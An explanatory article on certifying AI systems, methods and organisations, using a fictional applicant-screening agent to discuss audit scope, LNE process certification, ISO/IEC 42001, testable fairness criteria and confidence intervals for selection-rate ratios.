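# Certifying AI: what audits of a system, a method or an organisation verify, at the start and over time

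## What certification is and where it fits in managing AI risk

Certification is a formal written statement by an independent body, made after an audit, that an object meets published criteria. The Energy Star label on household appliances and the ISO 9001 certificate for quality management are long-standing examples. Certification of AI is more recent. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) surveyed certificates for AI systems and found one programme that the government of Malta had already launched and plans for others, including from the European Commission and the engineers' association IEEE.

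The formal vocabulary comes from ISO and IEC, which jointly publish international technical standards. Their *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines certification as attestation by a third party. Attestation means issuing a statement, based on a decision, that the object being certified demonstrably fulfils specified requirements. A third party is independent of the object's provider and has no interest in the object as a user. An audit gathers relevant information about the object and evaluates it objectively against the requirements, which must exist before the audit begins. The resulting statement provides assurance but is not in itself a contractual or legal guarantee.

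### The buyer's problem

A fictional firm of 120 people sells an AI agent that screens job applications. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks of several steps with little human intervention. This one reads each application, compares it with the vacancy and recommends whom to interview. The firm buys the model at the agent's core from another company rather than training its own.

A retail chain considering the agent can watch a demonstration and read the brochure, but it cannot see how the firm tested the agent, how often the agent passes over a qualified applicant, or what last month's update changed. The firm knows these things or could find them out. The retailer lacks this information both when it chooses a supplier and later, when it wants to know whether the supplier is keeping to the agreement.

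Cihon and colleagues divide the hidden qualities into two kinds. Outsiders can detect "credence" attributes, such as bias, but only as trends over many observations. A retailer with forty vacancies a year may never see enough cases to notice that the agent turns away older applicants more often. Outsiders can never observe "Potemkin" attributes, such as whether the firm tested the agent rigorously before release, because the evidence is inside the firm.

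Public documentation does little to close the gap. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded what developers disclose about 30 prominent agents. It found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries, and safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four agents. The index leaves out agents built for a single domain, such as hiring, but small vendors are unlikely to publish more than large ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of the companies that develop the most capable models, describes the effect on the market as adverse selection, because careful developers bear the cost of their precautions while less cautious ones can make similar claims at lower cost.

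The firm is also a buyer, and it lacks the same information about its model supplier. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues indexed depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if somebody has also audited the model it uses.

### Who checks whom

Every certificate belongs to a scheme, a set of rules that defines the object, criteria, audit procedure, validity and mark for one kind of certificate. The scheme owner develops and maintains these rules. It can be a government authority, a trade association or even a certification body.

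The certification body audits the client, here the 120-person firm, and issues, suspends or withdraws the certificate. It may be private or governmental, according to *Certification body*, a glossary entry from the European Union's railway agency (ERA) that reproduces the definition in the standard for product certifiers. An accreditation body formally recognises that the certification body is competent and impartial for a given kind of certificate. Relying parties are those who act on the result: the retailer, its insurer, a regulator, or an applicant deciding whether to contest a rejection.

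Certification bodies check clients, accreditation bodies check certification bodies, and accreditation bodies evaluate one another. On 1 January 2026 the Global Accreditation Cooperation took over the roles of two older associations, the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) and its counterpart for laboratories. *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*, a page from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), lists it as the single international authority on accreditation. Regional groups continue to support the peer evaluations, and existing accreditations remain recognised (IAF, 2026).

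ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), better known as ISO/IEC 42006, adds AI-specific requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems, which are the policies, roles, processes and records by which an organisation directs its work with AI. Accreditation bodies use the same text to assess those certification bodies.

The auditor compares evidence (records, observations, interviews, test results) with each criterion and documents every failure to meet a requirement as a major or minor nonconformity. The certificate covers only the sites, activities, systems, versions and uses that the certification body examined, which are called its scope. If the scope includes only a firm's English-language agent, the certificate does not cover its German-language agent.

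Cihon and colleagues identify two ways certification can fail. A certificate can be false because the client does not meet the criteria, or true but of little use because meeting the criteria does not achieve what the scheme's designers wanted. Accreditation guards mainly against the first failure. The second is mainly for the scheme owner to fix, since diligent auditing cannot make up for badly chosen criteria.

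### Four things that resemble a certificate

If the firm announces that its agent meets a standard, it is making what ISO/IEC calls a declaration, or first-party attestation. This is true even if the firm hires a consultant to do the internal audit, because work by an outsider whom the firm controls still counts as first-party work. Usage elsewhere is looser. For example, Cihon and colleagues call it "self-certification" when the applicant is also the certifier, and they point out the conflict of interest.

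An evaluation may do no more than measure something. Suppose a laboratory finds that the agent recommends qualified women for interview at 92 per cent of the rate for equally qualified men. This result is useful, but nobody can certify the agent until a criterion sets an acceptable rate and an independent body decides that the agent meets it. Much published work on AI audits lacks these elements. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of AI systems, sets three conditions for an audit: independent auditors, systematic adherence to a standard or certification, and evaluation of risks at the level of the whole system. More than half of the documents in the review specify no explicit role for the auditor. The documents in the review contain more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 qualities, and over 66 per cent of the audits are concepts or proposals.

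An auditor's attestation report comes closer to certification. In accounting, an auditor examines the claims a company makes about itself and gives an opinion on them. (In ISO/IEC usage, "attestation" also covers certificates.) Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, adapt this model to AI. Their assessor interviews the people involved with a system, from leaders to affected communities, grades each stage of the work against a matrix of good practice, and writes a report with recommendations. They tried the method on a document-tagging tool in a large company and on a tool for allocating housing assistance in a public agency. A certificate shows only that the audit was passed within a stated scope, so readers learn more from a report like this but have to do more of the judging themselves.

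A licence is legally required permission from a public authority to sell or operate. A certificate does not itself grant permission, but a law can require one before a product is sold, as European conformity assessment rules do for some products. Government agencies can also run certification schemes, so a document they issue is not necessarily a licence.

### Where certification sits in risk management

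*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue for general-purpose AI, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. It describes safety engineering as a loop of identifying, analysing and treating risks, verifying the treatment, communicating the result and reviewing the whole process. The loop continues after a product reaches the market.

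The hiring firm might identify a risk that the agent could mark down applicants with gaps in their employment history. It analyses the risk by estimating how often this happens and how much damage it does. It treats the risk by reconfiguring the agent, sending doubtful cases to a person, or withdrawing the feature. Someone then has to verify that the treatment exists and works, and communicate the finding to people who depend on it. When the model supplier ships a new version, the firm reviews all of this.

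Certification covers verification and communication, but not the decision about how much risk is acceptable. Gipiškis and colleagues consider that decision arguably the hardest step for general-purpose AI because it combines moral and technical judgement. They argue that, under the European Union's AI Act, the safety team or its managers should not make the moral judgement unilaterally, and that it should involve an inquiry into what society as a whole finds acceptable. Engineers at the edge of AI development cannot look up a threshold in a standard that the legislator has approved, as engineers in mature fields sometimes can.

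A certification body applies a threshold that a law, a scheme owner or the client has already set, and has no mandate to set one itself. If a scheme only requires each client to set a limit for wrongful rejections and keep to it, two competitors can hold the same certificate with very different limits.

*Responsible Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Herrera-Poyatos, Del Ser and colleagues, 2025) places certification at the end of the auditing process and before continuous monitoring in use, which fits the sequence above. It also credits certification with identifying and mitigating risks, on the grounds that thorough audits uncover biases and vulnerabilities. Certification can plausibly identify risks, but the client has to mitigate them. An auditor who finds that the agent marks down career breaks records a nonconformity, and the risk falls when the firm's engineers change the agent. The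 prospect of an audit may well get them to act sooner, and this incentive is a large part of Cihon and colleagues' case for certification.

The 2024 catalogue by Gipiškis and colleagues has a heading for auditing but none for certification. It counts audits as risk-management measures because its definition includes identifying a risk as well as treating it. It lists two auditing measures: access before deployment for third-party auditors whom the provider did not select, and audits with precisely scoped goals. It also lists three ways auditing can create risk. Auditors may have conflicts of interest. They may lack the knowledge or capacity to test properly, so that a pass implies more than their testing supports. They may also keep quiet about the risks they find, sometimes because they are obliged to, or fail to get cooperation from the people they audit. Certification has the same three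 problems, and it also attaches a public mark to a mistaken pass.

### One-off, periodic and continuous audits

A one-off audit supports a statement about the object as it stood on the day of the audit. The initial audit, on which the certification body bases the first certificate, is a one-off audit until another follows. Periodic auditing adds surveillance audits, which are partial and usually yearly, while the certificate is in force. In a continuous audit, evidence arrives at short set intervals or automatically while the system runs, a person or an automated tool judges it against the criteria, and the outcome affects the certificate, for example through suspension (a temporary restriction) or withdrawal (revocation). Without such consequences the activity is monitoring, which the firm may do for its own reasons. Drawing on earlier research, Cihon and colleagues advise assessing continuously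 rather than once, so that the information stays up to date. This advice has some force for AI, because if a supplier replaces the model in March, audit evidence collected in January describes a product that the firm no longer sells.

### How common official certification is

The broadest recent count comes from the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a November report from an international organisation based in Beijing. Its researchers assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to 31 August 2026. The indicator for "independent verification and continuous compliance review capacity" rests on six yes-or-no findings:

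1. The law requires specified AI systems to undergo third-party assessment, certification or an authority's safety assessment before use.
2. The government has set up or recognised an AI evaluation or certification scheme, which may be voluntary.
3. The national accreditation body covers certification of AI management systems.
4. Domestic organisations hold certificates for an AI management system or an AI product.
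5. Laws or official schemes require ongoing supervision or periodic reassessment of systems in use.
6. Since 2024, an authority or official programme has published conclusions on specific systems or organisations.

Each country receives the highest tier whose conditions it meets.

| Tier | Findings required |
|---|---|
| S | 1, at least one of 2 and 3, and both 5 and 6 |
| A | At least one of 1 and 2, and at least one of 5 and 6 |
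| B | At least one of 1, 2 and 3; or both 4 and 5 |
| C | 4 |
| D | Conditions for C not met |

At least ten of the 24 countries, or more than 40 per cent, reached tier S or A, which the researchers call "relatively stable arrangements". For incident reporting, a neighbouring indicator, only around a quarter did.

The figure is a loose guide to certification itself. A country can reach tier A without any certification scheme if it has a mandatory safety assessment by its own authorities and ongoing supervision. Another country might have a recognised scheme, an active accreditation body and many certified firms, yet be in tier B because it neither requires supervision nor publishes findings. The World Internet Conference counts licensing and other deployment approvals under a separate indicator, though an authority's safety assessment before use can closely resemble a licence.

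Thirteen of the 24 countries are high-income, and the availability of public information influenced which countries were selected. The researchers do not extrapolate to other countries. European Union regulations count for France, Germany and Italy, so a single law can produce a "yes" for three countries. A "no" means only that the researchers found no evidence in the sources they searched, so the true share may be higher.

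Fewer than 30 per cent of the countries reached tier S or A on another indicator, which combines mutual recognition of certification with dispute resolution and cross-border enforcement. The low share mostly reflects how few countries enforce AI rules across borders, and does not show that certificates seldom carry weight abroad. To reach tier A, a country needs joint investigations with other countries and rulings on foreign AI providers, together with a dispute or market-access mechanism. Its accreditation body's membership of an international recognition arrangement counts only towards tier S.

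## Choosing what to certify: an organisation, a method or a system

Before the hiring firm calls a certification body, it has to decide what the certificate should cover. Standards writers call this the object of conformity assessment, which is whatever the requirements apply to. ISO/IEC's *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2024), an early draft of guidance for scheme owners, lists many possible objects, including products, processes, data, designs, claims and people. A company that sells AI mostly has to choose between certifying the organisation, its method of working, or the system it sells.

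The guidance is still a draft. Public comment closes on 3 November 2026, according to a notice from DIN, the German standards institute (*ISO/IEC DIS 42007*, 2026). DAkkS, Germany's accreditation body, expects publication in late 2027.

What a company chooses to certify affects which documents it must submit when it applies. Under TÜV Rheinland's *TÜV 莱茵中国标志认证方案* (2024), an AI safety scheme for the Chinese market, a company that wants a management-system certificate submits its organisation chart, proof of staff competence, and the technical areas and addresses that the management system covers. A company that wants a product certificate submits the product's functional architecture, boundaries and interfaces, and a first set of top-level safety requirements. If the product certificate is based on tests, the company also submits a user manual, a safety assessment and any laboratory report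 it already has.

### An organisation certificate

For the hiring firm, the central sentence might read:

> The firm operates an AI management system that meets ISO/IEC 42001 for the development, sale and support of its applicant-screening agent at its head office.

ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for AI management systems. To certify a firm against it, an auditor reads the firm's policies and risk assessments, interviews staff, and follows a sample of cases through the records, for instance from a customer's complaint to the correction. This provides evidence that processes exist and that people follow them.

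A firm's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not evidence that its agent screens applicants well. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2026) point out in *CEDAR-42001* that an audit against the standard does not validate the technical safety or security of the systems an organisation manages. The certificate also does not show how ambitious the firm's objectives are, because the firm sets them itself. For that reason, some commenters on the ISO/IEC draft opposed any reliance on management systems and wanted schemes to focus on the AI system instead.

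### A system certificate

Here the sentence names a version and a use:

> Version 4.2 of the screening agent met the listed criteria for shortlisting English-language applications for shop jobs.

The ISO/IEC draft advises scheme owners to specify the system's intended purpose, its inputs and outputs, the life-cycle stages and properties under assessment, and any separate components that the scheme covers. European notified bodies also issue certificates for AI systems, under separate legal rules.

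Test results are the main evidence for certifying a system. *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023), which draws on the certification work of the Austrian testing company TÜV AUSTRIA, sets out what the tests require. The developer and the certifier define statistically which inputs the system will receive in its area of use, set minimum performance according to the risk, and then test the finished model on independent random samples. For the hiring agent, this means describing the mix of applications that shops receive, setting a maximum acceptable rate of wrongful rejections, and drawing test applications that the developers have never used. The paper presents TÜV AUSTRIA's certificate as the only one on the market at the time to cover the quality of the final product as well as its development, a comparison in which the company has a commercial interest.

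A system certificate covers only what falls within its scope and criteria. The ISO/IEC draft lists 25 properties that a scheme might cover, from accuracy to verifiability. Some commenters objected that evaluating all of them would take too long, and the drafters replied that a scheme owner would probably pick only a few. An agent could therefore be certified for accuracy and security without being examined for bias. The drafters also had not settled how much a patch can change a system before it needs a new assessment.

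### A method certificate

A method certificate concerns a defined way of working:

> The firm's processes for designing, developing, evaluating and maintaining machine-learning functions meet the requirements of the standard.

BSI's *ISO/IEC TR 17032*, a summary of the international guidance on certifying processes, describes a process as a set of linked activities that turn inputs into an intended result. The auditor looks at how engineers specify, build and test a product, which relates more directly to the product than a management system does. The certificate can cover several products, including ones the firm has not built yet.

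When Cihon and colleagues surveyed the field in 2021, existing programmes looked at development processes to varying degrees, but none certified the process itself. LNE, the French national laboratory for metrology and testing, introduced a certification that did so that year. According to *AI Processes Certification* (Delaborde, 2023), a presentation by the head of LNE's department for AI evaluation, the work started in September 2020 with a working group of large companies, small firms, consultancies and industry clusters. LNE put version 1 of the standard out for public comment and ran mock audits. Version 2 is the latest that Delaborde records, and LNE's current description, *Certification of processes for AI*, has the same four stages and audit cycle.

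The standard applies to any function that uses machine learning, in any sector. Delaborde describes the certificate as a guarantee that the developer designed the AI correctly, and adds that it is "not meant to certify the AI product itself". The requirements follow the life cycle:

| Stage | What the developer does | Examples of requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Turns a need into functional specifications | Acceptance criteria agreed with the customer; written design assumptions; a preliminary risk analysis |
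| Development | Turns the specifications into a version ready for evaluation | Representative, well-annotated and traceable data; control of overfitting (learning the training examples too closely); archived models |
| Evaluation | Checks that version against the specifications before release | A written protocol and metrics; separate roles for development and evaluation; repeatable measurements; tests in real operating conditions |
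| Maintenance | Keeps the function within its specifications after release | Control of any further learning; information for end users and feedback from customers |

LNE sets objectives and leaves the technical solutions to the developer, who has to document and justify them. This makes the standard usable for both a road-inspection tool and a hiring agent. It also means LNE does not set how accurate or fair a product must be. The developer agrees acceptance criteria with the customer, so in the hiring case the firm and the retailer would negotiate the tolerable rate of wrongful rejections without job applicants taking part.

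The standard also provides for a product sheet for customers, which covers the system's intended use and its limits, performance, maintenance and risks. A method certificate therefore gives a buyer some information about the system. LNE audits how the developer arrives at the performance figures but does not measure them itself.

LNE's *Certification de processus pour l'intelligence artificielle*, a leaflet for applicants, sets out the procedure. LNE studies the documents, carries out the initial audit, passes the file to a review committee and decides whether to certify. It carries out follow-up audits after 12 and 24 months and a renewal audit after three years.

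The first certificate went to Axionable, a consultancy with 50 employees in Paris and Montreal. ActuIA, a French news site on AI, reports that LNE audited all of Axionable's processes, including its method for delivering client projects, and that LNE verifies how a company works rather than the results it obtains. Axionable had helped draw up the certification, alongside Orange, Thales, Michelin and others. Such participation is common in standard-setting, but it makes Axionable's success weaker evidence that an outsider could meet the requirements.

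According to DataLab Group's *Responsible and trustworthy AI* (2024), LNE certified the method that the bank Crédit Agricole's DataLab uses to produce AI solutions in February 2023, after a year's work by the team. The DataLab checks every delivery of data and archives the proof, uses one tool to control all the modelling stages, and monitors models in use. An auditor can inspect all of these. The same team has published research that found document-processing models easy to attack with manipulated inputs, and found that training on such inputs helped. A customer cannot learn from the method certificate whether a particular DataLab model had that training.

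LNE's publicity also quotes a spokesman for the road builder Colas, who says the certification of "notre solution Infracare" (our Infracare solution) reassures potential customers. That wording describes a certificate for a method as if it covered the product. The DataLab does the same when it puts its account under a heading about the certification of its AI systems. So does LNE in *ISO 42001 certification*, a page that recommends combining the two certificates and says the process certification reliably demonstrates levels of performance and robustness. Delaborde's narrower description is the accurate one. agrifoodTEF's *Certification of AI processes by LNE*, a service description from a European testing network for agriculture, comes closer to it with the phrase "certified methodology".

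The hiring firm could apply to LNE, which accepts suppliers and integrators as well as developers. But the firm buys its model, so it would have little to show an auditor about training data or overfitting. The audit would probably focus on design, evaluation and maintenance, and training would remain the model supplier's responsibility.

### Drawing conclusions from one object to another

Suppose the firm holds an organisation certificate and deserves it. Its engineers write down what the agent should do, test every release against that specification, log the results and obtain a manager's approval. Nobody thought of career breaks when writing the specification, so the test set contains hardly any. The release passes and every record the auditor samples is in order, but the agent marks down parents returning to work.

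Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues (2024) tried out an audit procedure on AI systems in two organisations. In *Pragmatic auditing*, they describe this weakness in general terms: an auditor who checks a system against the developers' own definition of quality cannot find blind spots in the design. They suggest that developers write a structured argument for why the system is good enough, so that the auditor can challenge the argument's assumptions. Auditors can also devise their own tests, but this makes audits harder to compare. The evaluation stage of LNE's standard has the same weakness because it verifies a system against specifications the developer has already set. However, the requirement to identify potential biases gives the auditor some room to ask about career breaks.

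A good system can also come from a firm that cannot maintain it. Imagine that version 4.2 passes every test because one gifted engineer built it and wrote the tests. After she leaves, the supplier withdraws the underlying model. The firm switches to the replacement for version 4.3, but nobody left can repeat her tests. The certificate for version 4.2 was correct, but the retailer is now using version 4.3. An organisation audit would have had a fair chance of exposing the problem, since it covers staff competence and control of changes.

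*Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications* (Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues, 2023) gives a worked example of the step from method to system. It proposes assessing the training data, the training process and the finished model separately, and issuing either a certificate for each or a combined one. It applies this to a program that detects malicious software from a computer's performance measurements, assessing the program's robustness against attackers who disturb those measurements to hide what their software is doing.

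The training data passed, because a search found no samples planted by an attacker. The training process failed, because it used neither of the hardening techniques that the criteria required. The researchers also tested the model on disguised malware, and it detected none, when it had to detect more than 95 per cent to pass. A buyer who saw only the certificate for the data would have acquired a detector that any attacker able to disguise malware in this way could evade.

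Anisetti and colleagues attribute the model's failure to the gaps in the training process. This is plausible, but the example does not include a detector retrained with both techniques, so it does not show that a compliant process would have produced a compliant model. They also describe how a system can resist an attack without a protective method behind it. Some attackers study a model's predictions to work out whether a particular record was in the training data. If the application returns only a label, this attack fails, even though the developers took no specific precaution. An auditor of the method would therefore find a gap that a tester of the system would not.

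A certificate for an organisation, a method or a system can still be some evidence about the other two. For example, firms that separate development from evaluation probably catch more faults, though none of these works measures how many more. A buyer who needs to know about the agent should not rely only on a certificate for the firm.

### CEDAR-42001 and the limits of an organisation audit

Surve and colleagues, at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev, tried to get more technical information out of an organisation audit with CEDAR-42001, a method for AI that acts on the physical world, such as vehicles and robots. An organisation audit usually produces a list of clauses that the organisation meets or fails, and an engineer cannot tell from this list which part of a machine needs attention.

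One method for auditing an organisation against ISO/IEC 42001 uses 159 questions drawn from the standard's main clauses. For each question, an assessor records the evidence, judges how far the organisation meets the requirement, and notes how serious a failure would be. A program then applies 26 rules in order of priority and returns one of five findings: conformity, opportunity for improvement, minor nonconformity, major nonconformity or not assessed.

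The program keeps that finding in a second stage and adds a diagnosis. The assessor has assigned the evidence either to the organisation's governance or to one of seven layers of the machine, from motors and sensors up to human supervision. The assessor has also scored the practice from 0 to 4 on traceability, consistent operation, monitoring, improvement and coordination across layers. The program uses these scores to derive a maturity level and identify what holds the practice back. It then sets a target that rises with the possible harm and recommends an action. The same entries always produce the same result, but two assessors might enter different judgements, and Surve and colleagues have not tested how often assessors would agree.

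The method was tried on Meridian Robotics, an invented company with a full set of invented records. Meridian handles mechanical safety well, with an independent emergency stop and validated stopping distances. It manages its AI less well. Nobody monitors the model's performance in service, assurance of a bought-in perception model is incomplete, and the management system excludes the network that carries stop commands to the robots.

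| Result for Meridian | Number |
|---|---|
| Audit questions | 159 |
| Conforming | 143 |
| Opportunity for improvement | 1 |
| Minor nonconformities | 8 |
| Major nonconformities | 7 |
| Conforming answers with "high assurance" | 49 |

On conformity alone, Meridian meets 89.9 per cent of the requirements. Only 34.3 per cent of the conforming answers reach "high assurance", defined as an average of at least 2.5 for monitoring, improvement and coordination. Under four other definitions, the share ranged from 22.4 to 46.2 per cent. Monitoring in the sensing layer averages 0.8 out of 4, a weakness that a count of nonconformities would not reveal.

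These percentages depend on choices by the researchers, who wrote the weaknesses into Meridian's records, scored them and set the threshold for high assurance. A conforming answer below that threshold indicates thin evidence but does not prove that a control fails. A certification body would expect Meridian to correct the major nonconformities before it issued a certificate, but 94 conforming answers would still fall below the threshold. The exercise shows that an organisation can meet a clause while doing little to monitor or improve the practice behind it, but not how many certified organisations are in that position.

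The second application was to a real accident. In October 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco. The taxi stopped, then began a programmed manoeuvre to pull over while the pedestrian was still underneath. Surve and colleagues tried to answer their 159 questions from the public record. They found enough evidence to answer 51, and 50 of those answers showed nonconformities. The researchers had expected this, because accident investigators write about what went wrong and seldom record routine work that went right.

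Two of the findings illustrate what the second stage adds:

| | Communication and disclosure | Behaviour after the collision |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity finding | Major nonconformity | Major nonconformity |
| Location | Governance | AI decision-making and control |
| Maturity | Initial (the lowest level) | Initial (the lowest level) |
| What holds it back | Monitoring | Improvement |
| Direction of the remedy | Disclosure, accountability and review | Validation of the control logic, with a safe stationary state |

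An ordinary audit list would show two major nonconformities of equal rank. Adding their locations lets managers see that one belongs to the people who deal with regulators and the other to the engineers who program the vehicle. Other findings were that the car failed to keep track of the pedestrian and that the remote assistants lacked the time or means to intervene.

The Cruise case is weak evidence about certification. ISO/IEC published the standard in December 2023, after the accident, and the researchers do not treat Cruise as a company that conformed to it. They also worked with hindsight, using the same reports to score the company and to interpret the scores, so the exercise cannot show that an audit would have given warning. CEDAR-42001 helps an auditor decide where technical tests should come next, but it does not test vehicles itself. The hiring firm could do the same by noting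 whether each finding concerns the bought model, the firm's own instructions to the model, or the human review of recommendations.

### The firm's choice

Commenters on the ISO/IEC draft disagreed about whether to combine certification of an AI system with certification of its developer's management system. Some considered the two certificates together the strongest basis for trust. Others replied that many product schemes already examine the producer's management system, and that a new label such as "joint certification" would only confuse buyers. Both sides accept that product tests and checks on the producer belong together.

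A small firm may not be able to pay for all three certificates at once. Delaborde lists the cost of testing, the lack of test methods and the differences between sectors as possible obstacles to product certification. If the firm releases two versions a year, a system certificate is worth the expense because it addresses the retailer's most pressing question. If the firm changes the agent every few weeks, each certificate would soon describe an old version, so it would do better to certify its method first and give buyers the test results for each release. An organisation certificate makes most sense once the firm has several products, or once customers require it in tenders.

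| Who asks | Question | Object that answers it | What speaks for this choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Does the version on offer pass over qualified older applicants? | System | Tests concern that version and use, provided that the criteria include age |
| Buyer | Will the firm test the agent again when the model supplier changes the model? | Method | The audit covers evaluation and maintenance, and the certificate can outlast a single version |
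| Regulator | Does this product meet the legal requirements for screening applicants? | System | The requirements depend on what the product does and where customers use it |
| Regulator | Who in the firm has to act on a serious fault? | Organisation | The auditor examines responsibilities, reporting and corrective action |
| Insurer | Could one fault lead to claims from many customers? | System and organisation | Tests show how often the agent errs, and the firm's records show whether staff would notice and contain a fault |
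| Insurer | Will the firm develop its next product with the same care? | Method | The same way of working applies to new products within the scope |
| Job applicant | Did anyone test the agent on people with a history like mine? | System | The test criteria and samples can name the groups covered |
| Job applicant | Was my own rejection a mistake? | None | Only a review of the individual decision can settle this |

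## Writing criteria that an auditor can test

Whichever certificate the hiring firm chooses, the auditor needs something definite to compare the evidence with. "The agent treats applicants fairly" is too vague, because two competent auditors could examine the same records and reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake. A scheme owner who wants them to agree has to turn the principle into a testable criterion, step by step:

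| Step | Example for the hiring agent |
|---|---|
| Principle | The agent treats applicants fairly |
| Requirement | The agent recommends applicants from groups A and B for interview at similar rates |
| Indicator | The recommendation rate for group B divided by the rate for group A |
| Threshold | At least 0.8 |
| Decision rule | How the auditor allows for chance before passing or failing the agent |
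| Evidence | A complete log of recommendations by a named version, a record of each applicant's group, and the calculation |

Each step excludes some readings of the principle. Fairness could also mean that equally qualified applicants have equal chances, or that rejected applicants can get an explanation, and the requirement in the table covers neither. The value of the indicator depends on the stage of hiring at which it is measured. If recruiters often overrule the agent, the ratio among the people it recommends will differ from the ratio among those who get an interview. If the firm does not know which group its applicants belong to, nobody can apply the criterion.

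### The Fraunhofer catalogue

Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023) provide a detailed model for writing criteria that an auditor can test in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The guideline is better known as the Fraunhofer AI assessment catalogue, after the German research institute where most of them work. Developers use it to document an application, and assessors use that documentation to judge the application and plan further tests.

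The developer starts with a profile of what the application does, where customers will use it and how it is built. The catalogue applies to the whole application, not just the machine-learning model. In the hiring case, an assessor would also look at the firm's instructions to the model it bought, the software that filters the model's answers and the screen on which recruiters see them.

The catalogue divides trustworthiness into six dimensions. Three of them are fairness, reliability and transparency. The others cover data protection, safety together with security, and the balance between the system's autonomy and human control. The work follows the same order in each:

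1. **Protection requirements.** The developer rates how much damage could result if the application fell short in this dimension. A hiring agent has a high need for protection in fairness and a low one in physical safety.
2. **Risks and objectives.** Each dimension contains one or more risk areas. Fairness has two, unfair treatment itself and "control of dynamics", which concerns changes after the assessment. Reliability has five, including robustness and the handling of uncertainty. The developer analyses each risk and sets an objective.
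3. **Criteria.** The developer states what would count as reaching the objective, with a number where possible. The catalogue lists established indicators to choose from.
4. **Measures.** The developer documents precautions in the data, the AI component, the surrounding software and the operation of the system. The hiring firm might add applications with career breaks to its test data, remove names before the model reads an application, send doubtful rejections to a recruiter, and recalculate the ratio every month.
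5. **Overall judgement.** The assessor decides whether the measures are enough for each risk area, summarises the dimension, and finally weighs the dimensions against one another.

The last weighing is necessary because improving one dimension can harm another. Poretschkin and colleagues give the example of publishing a model's settings, which makes the model more transparent but can help attackers. The hiring firm faces a similar conflict because it has to record older applicants' ages to measure fairness towards them, which data protection would discourage.

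The catalogue does not set a threshold for every use. Poretschkin and colleagues argue that quality criteria depend heavily on context, and that software for analysing job applications needs a different evaluation from software that inspects car bodies. That is reasonable, but it leaves each firm to choose its own threshold. A scheme owner who wants comparable certificates can use the catalogue to draft criteria but will have to find the thresholds elsewhere.

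### Process criteria and outcome criteria

"The firm assesses bias before each release" is a process criterion. An auditor can check it with little effort by asking for the report, comparing its date with the release date and interviewing the person who wrote it. The same wording works for any product and any version.

However, a firm can assess bias, find a ratio of 0.5, file the report, release the agent and still comply. The scheme owner can tighten the wording by naming the groups, prescribing a method and requiring a manager to sign off the result. This makes carelessness harder, but a firm can still pass the audit with a bad result.

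"The selection-rate ratio is at least 0.8" is an outcome criterion, which takes more work to test. The firm needs data on group membership, which many applicants decline to give and data-protection law restricts. It also needs enough applicants from each group, and it has to repeat the measurement for each new version, perhaps even for each customer, since a bank and a supermarket attract different applicants.

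An outcome criterion also has gaps. It covers only the groups it names, so a test for sex and age can miss parents returning to work. It does not show why a result is poor. A useless product can pass it. An agent that recommended people at random would have a ratio close to 1 in the long run, so the scheme also needs a criterion for accuracy.

Much depends on the choice of indicator. CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023* (2023), the European edition of an international report on bias, covers four by name:

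- Demographic parity compares selection rates among all applicants.
- Equality of opportunity compares them among qualified applicants only.
- Predictive equality compares how often the system wrongly selects unqualified applicants.
- Equalized odds requires both of the last two comparisons to come out equal.

Suppose the agent recommends 60 of 200 applicants in group A and 22 of 100 in group B. The ratio of the selection rates is 0.73. Suppose also that 100 applicants in group A and 40 in group B were qualified, and that the agent recommended only qualified people. It then recommended 60 per cent of the qualified applicants in group A and 55 per cent of those in group B, a ratio of 0.92. The same recommendations fail a threshold of 0.8 on the first indicator and pass it on the second. The second indicator looks more relevant to hiring, but somebody has to decide who was qualified, and if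 that judgement comes from past hiring decisions, it may contain the bias that the test is supposed to detect.

A scheme will usually need both a criterion that sets a limit on the outcome and one that requires the firm to investigate and act when it breaches that limit.

### Sample size and the decision rule

The agent recommended 60 of 200 people from group A and 22 of 100 from group B, a selection-rate ratio of about 0.73, so it seems to fail a required minimum of 0.8. But if it had recommended two more people from group B, the ratio would have been exactly 0.8 and the agent would have passed.

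The auditor wants to know how the agent treats applicants in general, and these 300 people are only a sample. A 95 per cent confidence interval gives a range of long-run ratios that are reasonably compatible with the sample. A common way to calculate it uses logarithms:

1. The natural logarithm of the ratio, 0.733, is −0.310.
2. The standard error of that logarithm is √(1/60 − 1/200 + 1/22 − 1/100), or 0.217.
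3. Moving 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives −0.736 and 0.115.
4. Converting these back from logarithms gives 0.48 and 1.12.

So the agent might recommend people from group B about half as often as people from group A, or slightly more often. More applicants would narrow the range, even if the selection rates stayed the same:

| Applicants in A and B | Recommended | Ratio | 95% interval |
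|---|---|---|---|
| 200 and 100 | 60 and 22 | 0.73 | 0.48 to 1.12 |
| 2,000 and 1,000 | 600 and 220 | 0.73 | 0.64 to 0.84 |
| 20,000 and 10,000 | 6,000 and 2,200 | 0.73 | 0.70 to 0.77 |

With 3,000 applicants, the auditor can be fairly confident that the agent favours group A, but needs roughly 7,200 at these rates to be fairly confident that the true ratio is below 0.8. Testing for rare failures, such as disclosing an applicant's data, can require far larger samples.

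A criterion that gives only the threshold leaves the auditor to choose among several decision rules, and they lead to different verdicts on the original 300 applicants:

| Decision rule | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Pass if the measured ratio is at least 0.8 | Fail |
| Pass unless the whole interval is below 0.8 | Pass |
| Pass only if the whole interval is at or above 0.8 | Fail |

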